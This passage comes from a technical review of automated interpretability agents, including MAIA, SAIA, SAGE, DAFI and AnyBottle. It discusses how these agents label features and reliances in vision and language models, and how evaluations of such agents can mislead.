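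Other mistakes came from the tools. Stable Diffusion sometimes gave an attribute to the wrong object, or added and omitted things. InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed too much of the picture. It had particular trouble with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase. The team told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt. That reduced the failures, but every edit then adds something new, which could itself affect the activation.

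Repeating an edit doesn't help much if the editing model often fails. At the success rate that Chen and colleagues later measured for InstructPix2Pix, three independent attempts to replace a leash would all fail about a quarter of the time. MAIA would then conclude that the leash doesn't matter, unless it checked the pictures closely. New instances of GPT-4V can catch such failures, but only if MAIA calls them.

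The choice of vision-language model mattered too. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in place of GPT-4V. Both models tended to describe the images instead of revising their hypotheses, and they copied the examples in the documentation. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated. LLaVA-NeXT often wrote code that did not run, and it accepted only one image at a time.

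These results are from early 2024, and vision-language models and image editors have improved a great deal since then. *AnyBottle*, from October 2026, still uses MAIA, but with vision-language models that run on the researchers' own computers. MAIA labels SAE features and the units of concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that score a set of concepts and then use those scores to choose a class. It receives the exemplars at the start, can edit existing images, and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. MAIA's instructions recommend only one to three prompts or edits at a time, so small samples could remain a problem unless it returns to the same question in later rounds.

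*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* also builds on MAIA's interface. Its agent uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has an added stage in which it tests its conclusion and starts again if the conclusion fails. In the underwater example, that stage would have required MAIA to generate more images before finishing.

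## Agents that test and revise their conclusions

MAIA could end an investigation based on one underwater scene because it didn't have to test its description first. Later agents must test their descriptions and return to experimenting if a description fails. Their descriptions mostly perform better than those written in one step, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the agents' choice of experiments.

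### SAIA's test of its own conclusion

SAIA, which *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* introduced in October 2025, studies output scores. A user gives it a model and a concept, such as CLIP and "teacher", and SAIA looks for attributes that the model relies on to recognise the concept, such as a classroom. It first investigates in much the same way as MAIA, although it can also edit real exemplars. When it reaches a conclusion, a second stage begins:

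1. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images should contain the object, but only the first ten should have the attribute.
2. An image generator, FLUX.1-dev, draws the images, and the model under study scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA returns its conclusion.
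4. Otherwise, SAIA receives the images with their prompts and scores, along with ten exemplars. It writes new hypotheses and starts experimenting again.

In step 4, the instructions attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make it easier for SAIA to give it up.

SAIA first concluded that one teddy bear detector favoured educational settings. In the self-test, images of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis to child interaction. The two ideas are easy to confuse because pictures of classrooms usually contain children.

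SAIA runs for at most ten rounds, then returns the conclusion that best matched the model's scores. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

### Detectors with planted reliances

To measure SAIA's accuracy, the researchers built 130 detectors that each rely on a known attribute. An object detector scores the object, and a second model checks for the attribute. If the object is missing, the output is a low random number. If both are present, the output is the object detector's score, and if only the attribute is missing, that score shrinks by a fraction α. For example, a detector that relies on red buses might give a red bus 0.8. With α = 0.9 it would give an equally clear blue bus 0.08, and with α = 0.5 it would give it 0.4. (The paper calls α the multiplier itself, but also says that a higher α means a stronger reliance, which is only true if the multiplier is 1 − α.)

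The 18 kinds of reliance cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as an open umbrella), and the gender or age of a person with the object. About 30 of the detectors reverse a stereotype, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties on women.

The main measure, the predictiveness score, resembles the self-test. A language model uses the description to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, and the predictiveness score is the share of images for which the prediction is right. The paper compares SAIA with three alternatives:

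- a description based only on exemplars, as in MILAN;
- an agent like MAIA, with SAIA's tools and language model but no self-test;
- ten independent runs of that agent, from which the researchers keep the description with the highest predictiveness score.

SAIA did better than all three, and its average score rose over the rounds towards the level that correct descriptions reach. The paper plots the gain per round but doesn't give the numbers. With α = 0.9 the scores levelled off fairly early, whereas with α = 0.5 they fluctuated at first and SAIA needed more rounds. The comparison with ten independent runs is the most informative, because those runs also involved many attempts and selection among them. SAIA's advantage therefore seems to come partly from learning why a conclusion failed.

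A second measure suggests a smaller advantage for SAIA. GPT-4 received the correct description and chose which of two candidates was closer to it. With α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's description over those of the three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons, and the preference was weaker with α = 0.5. The two results may still be consistent, since GPT-4 had to choose even when both descriptions were right. If the two descriptions were equally good in 80% of comparisons, and GPT-4 chose SAIA's in half of those and in all the others, SAIA would get 60%.

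SAIA scored lower on the detectors that reverse a stereotype but still improved over the rounds. The paper suggests that the language model's expectations may limit the hypotheses SAIA considers.

### Reliances in CLIP and YOLOv8

The researchers also ran SAIA on two existing models, CLIP and YOLOv8. CLIP's score was the similarity between an image and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8, an object detector trained here for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers best from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

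The researchers then used SAIA's descriptions to select real photographs with and without each attribute. The average scores were:

| Model and concept | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
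| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All ten comparisons are in the predicted direction, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the type of image. For CLIP, the differences are smaller in real photographs, and the difference for wine glasses nearly disappears. For YOLOv8, the differences are much larger.

The photographs are not edited pairs, so other differences could contribute. For instance, pedestrians away from a crosswalk might be smaller or partly hidden. Replacing the crosswalk with plain road in the same photograph would be a better test.

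Even when a model does rely on an attribute, that is not always a fault. A person's face does not show that they are a teacher, so CLIP can use little except the setting to identify one. A car that fails to detect people away from crosswalks is much more worrying. SAIA's users have to judge for themselves whether a reliance is a fault.

### SAGE tests several explanations at once

Two agents apply the same idea to SAE features of language models. In SAGE (Han et al., November 2025), GPT-5 reads ten exemplars of a feature from Neuronpedia and writes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is correct, and SAGE measures the activation. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another text. It can accept several explanations, so the final description of a polysemantic feature can include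 several meanings.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-step method on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same source of exemplars. Generative accuracy measures how reliably new text based on the explanation activates the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the explanation predicts activations on text that the method had not seen. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

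| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE improved generative accuracy by 0.23 to 0.33, but predictive accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.12. This difference is not very surprising, because SAGE uses its rounds to look for explanations that produce activating text, and even a description that is too narrow can do that.

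SAGE's descriptions are often narrower than Neuronpedia's. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature of GPT-OSS-20b as land-based contexts such as habitats, animals or planets. SAGE found that the feature responds strongly to the word "terrestrial" and to fragments of it, and weakly to "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list.

### DAFI repairs the part that failed

DAFI, the agent that Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, also tests sentences that fall just outside its description. Its Input score is the harmonic mean of activation coverage and boundary rejection. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the Input score is

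2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72,

compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance more when the imbalance is larger. With values of 1 and 0.1, it would be only 0.18.

DAFI also describes how the feature affects the model's output. It amplifies the feature in a text that activates it and records which next tokens become more or less likely. The Output score measures how much of the increase the description accounts for, and is lower if the description also covers tokens that became less likely. DAFI then writes a functional description of how the input and output are connected, and a language model rates this description from 1 to 5.

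To pass, a set of descriptions needs coverage and rejection of at least 0.8 each, an Output score of at least 0.5 and a functional rating of at least 4. If a set fails, DAFI tries to repair only the part that failed. When coverage is low, for example, it can narrow the description to the tokens that activated the feature. When rejection is low, it can add exclusions and write harder near misses. It keeps the evidence that the repair does not affect, tries up to ten rounds, and returns the best complete set.

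On 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, the share of descriptions that passed all the criteria rose from 8% for the first descriptions to 80% after an average of 2.9 rounds. This overstates the improvement somewhat, because DAFI revises its descriptions to meet these criteria and stops as soon as they do. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold for coverage and rejection from 0.8 to 0.9, the final share fell to 49.6%, still far above the 6.4% of first descriptions that met the stricter standard.

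DAFI also saves successful repairs as "skills", written advice for later features. After it had worked on 120 features, its pass rate on 50 other features rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the gain in the pass rate came from the first 20 features. On a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, the skills raised the Input score from 75.3 to 80.5 and reduced token use by 14.5%.

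### DAFI against SAGE and a coding agent

Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE and with Token Change, which describes a feature's effect on the output in one step. They also gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Claude Code ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same language model as DAFI, and received DAFI's nine processing steps as scripts and the criteria for passing. It had to work out for itself how to repair a failed description.

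| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Functional rating | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3 | – | – | 796,000 |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8 | – | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, limited | 25 | 84.0 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, unlimited | 25 | 94.0 | 54.8 | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4 | 66.7 | 4.0 | 758,000 |

DAFI's Input score was 13.1 points higher than SAGE's, and DAFI used slightly fewer tokens even though it also described the output. Most of the difference in score comes from boundary rejection, which was 91.2% for DAFI and 72.8% for SAGE. Coverage was 91.6% for DAFI and 84.6% for SAGE. The comparison somewhat favours DAFI, because rejecting near misses is part of its goal.

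With no limit on tokens, Claude Code got a higher Input score than DAFI but used 17.5 times as many tokens. Its token use varied widely, with a median of 8.7 million and a maximum of 52.9 million. The limited version could not start another round after using as many tokens as DAFI, but it could finish the current one, so it still used four times as many as DAFI. Only 2 of its 25 features passed all the criteria, compared with 19 for the unlimited version. DAFI's fixed repair rules thus seem to reduce token use greatly, but a general agent can write equally good input descriptions if it has enough tokens.

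### Input and output meanings often differ

Of the 250 features, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed. Liu and colleagues used a language model, with some review by the researchers, to sort these features by how the two descriptions were related:

- In 29.3%, the meaning was the same. One feature responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone".
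- In 63.7%, the meanings were different but connected. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.
- In 7.0%, there was no clear connection. One feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The last two groups make up the headline figure of 70.7%. That figure depends on where one draws the line between the same meaning and a related one, and someone else might count tourism and Malibu as the same concept. Two researchers who independently labelled 40 features agreed on only 70% of them. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the examples do show that exemplars can be a poor guide to what a feature does. Amplifying the tourism feature would mainly make the names of particular places more likely.

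### Naming only the concepts that a task needs

Repeated experiments take time as well as tokens. A ten-round SAIA run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor. A conclusion reached in two to four rounds therefore takes 20 to 80 minutes. At that speed, an agent as slow as SAIA would need between seven months and two and a half years to describe all of the roughly 16,000 features in one of the SAEs that DAFI was tested on. DAFI would need about 12 billion tokens for the same job.

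*AnyBottle*, from October 2026, avoids this by choosing which SAE features matter for a task before naming any of them. It starts with an ordinary classifier and builds a simpler one that uses only a few features, which the paper calls concepts. In each round, it finds the images on which the two classifiers differ most, then looks for regions that the original relies on but the simpler one doesn't. It then adds whichever feature active in those regions best accounts for the remaining difference. A MAIA-style agent names the concepts at the end.

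The number of concepts to name varies a lot between tasks, although the paper describes it as a few dozen. It averaged 145 over six image datasets, with accuracy only 0.4 percentage points below the original classifiers', and ranged from 23 to 100 on two text datasets. At SAIA's speed, naming 145 concepts would take two to eight days, and a person could then check all the names.

This only helps someone with a particular task in mind. A researcher looking for unexpected features anywhere in a model would still have to search the whole SAE. The simpler classifier also imitates the original, including any reliance on watermarks or backgrounds. Correct names would therefore reveal such faults but not remove them. *AnyBottle* leaves verifying MAIA's names to future work.

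### An agent against a single pass

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent learns more by choosing its own experiments than by reading a fixed set of results. They used six circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task in a language model. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers had already described the circuits' components, most of which were attention heads. Each circuit had between 8 and 64 components.

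The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, could look at which tokens a head attends to and which output words the intermediate results favour. It could also replace a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and see how the prediction changed. In each round, it wrote three to five hypotheses and designed new experiments, often using prompts it had written. It made 6,382 tool calls in total, an average of 14.2 per component analysis.

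In the single-pass version, the same language model received the results of these tools for ten prompts, with randomly chosen alternatives for the replacement experiments. It then wrote its description without running anything else. GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions each new one matched.

Both versions matched many of the published descriptions, but neither did so consistently, and the agent did no better overall than the single pass. One likely reason is that the fixed evidence was already good. It came from prompts designed for the task and, unlike a list of exemplars, included causal experiments. The judge also had only two to seven published groups to choose from for each circuit, so a rough description could be enough for a match.

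The measure also left out how the agent reached its answer. For example, the agent tested whether a head that helps to complete "gave a drink to" also works with "talked to", or with a company and a client instead of two people. Such tests could show that the head's role is wider or narrower than its published description, but this would not improve the match.

### Doubtful answers and memorised ones

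Some of the published descriptions may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples from the Pile and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the reference answer.

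Conversely, an agent can give the right answer without discovering it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit in the Mary and John task, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge was easy to miss during the experiments because it never said that it recognised the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes. For another circuit, Claude did not recall the findings but could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

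To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly rearranged ones:

(1 − α) × original result + α × rearranged result.

If Claude were only reproducing memorised answers, noise should make little difference to accuracy. Accuracy hardly fell up to α = 0.7 (this α is unrelated to SAIA's), but it dropped substantially beyond that for both the agent and the single pass, so memorisation alone cannot explain the results.

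The stable accuracy up to 0.7 is harder to interpret. Suppose that "Mary" has a probability of 0.6 in one result, and the rearrangement moves that 0.6 to "table" and gives "Mary" 0. At α = 0.7, "Mary" gets 0.18 and "table" gets 0.42, so the wrong word ranks above the correct one. But over ten prompts, the correct name would keep appearing near the top, while the wrong word would change each time. Claude might have recovered the pattern by comparing the prompts, or it might have supplied the answer from memory.

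### Swapping components instead of consulting experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no reference answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what information it passes on (OV). For each swap, they measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the model's predictions before and after, which is 0 if the predictions are identical. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

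*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½(√JSD(KQ) + √JSD(OV)).

An agent's descriptions imply that certain heads belong together, and the distances show whether they are in fact interchangeable. The silhouette score compares *a*, a head's average distance to its own group, with *b*, its average distance to the nearest other group:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. Averaged over all heads, the results for five of the six circuits were:

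| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Single pass, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored best or joint best in every circuit. This suggests that the experts were mostly right about which heads belong together, even if some descriptions were doubtful. The agent outscored the single pass on the first two circuits and scored slightly worse on the other three, so this measure doesn't show a clear advantage for the agent either.

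The test checks how an agent groups the heads but not how it describes them, so an agent could group them correctly and describe them all wrongly. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look interchangeable, whatever they respond to. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and say that it does not solve all the problems they found.

### When choosing experiments helps

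Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a more favourable result for SAE features. Their agent started with a one-step description and revised it up to four times. They ranked all the versions using seven measures. A revised version came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet, although the Claude figure covers only 60 features. The improvement usually appeared in the first or second round of revision.

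These percentages do not clearly show that revision helps. If the original and its four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. If the four revisions were nearly identical to one another, that figure would be closer to 50%. The right baseline is somewhere in between. Comparing only the original and final versions, on new test sentences, would be more convincing.

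The case for letting an agent choose its experiments is stronger when the initial evidence fits more than one plausible explanation. In the Spawrious experiment, for example, MAIA selected units much better by putting the dogs in new settings than GPT-4V did from exemplars alone. Similarly, one of DAFI's features did not respond to any token until DAFI tried "Despite" as a context.

An agent helps less when the fixed evidence already includes the important comparisons, as it largely did in the study by Haklay and colleagues. For a large set of components, it may therefore be best to start by describing each one in a single pass over varied examples, including near misses. An agent could then revise only the descriptions that fail a test, since extra rounds are most likely to change those.

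### Errors that a self-test can miss

An agent that tests its own conclusion can still be wrong if the test has the same flaw as the original experiments. Suppose a model's score for "teacher" depends on whiteboards, but SAIA concludes that it depends on classrooms. If the image generator puts a whiteboard in every classroom and never in a park or an office, all 20 images in the self-test will fit the wrong conclusion. Repeating the test with new prompts will not help, because the generator will keep adding whiteboards to classrooms.

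Something like this may have happened with one of the two-attribute detectors, which responded to either wooden benches or benches on beaches. SAIA concluded that the detector favoured traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so an image generator would probably make them wooden, and the detector would give them high scores.

The researchers ran two tests of how well SAIA handles a faulty generator. In the first, they replaced half of the generator's prompts with blanks, so that it drew unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. This fault is fairly easy to spot because the pictures do not match what SAIA requested.

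The second test used a tie detector that relies on a man being present. The researchers replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" in anywhere from 0% to 100% of cases, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the right answer every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. The unaltered generator already has this bias and almost always draws a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. The result is encouraging, but it concerns a single detector, and SAIA's instructions listed gender, though not whiteboards, as a possible bias.

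*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* uses FLUX for the self-test and DALL-E 3 for the final evaluation, so a peculiarity of FLUX should not raise both scores. But both generators were trained on pictures of the world, and both may tend to put whiteboards in classrooms. Replacing the whiteboard in a classroom photograph with a plain wall would directly test whether the model relies on the whiteboard.

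Text has a similar problem. In DAFI, the same language model writes the descriptions and the test sentences, and judges the output and functional descriptions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol repeat these judgements, and it agreed with 87.1% of the pass decisions for the output and 80.4% for the functional description. This is a useful check on the judge, but it does not cover the test sentences behind the Input score. Because the language model chooses those sentences, a description can get a perfect score and still omit a strongly activating input, as the description of the Italian-article feature omitted "InThe". Inputs chosen without reference to the description, from a corpus or a scan of the vocabulary, could reveal such cases.
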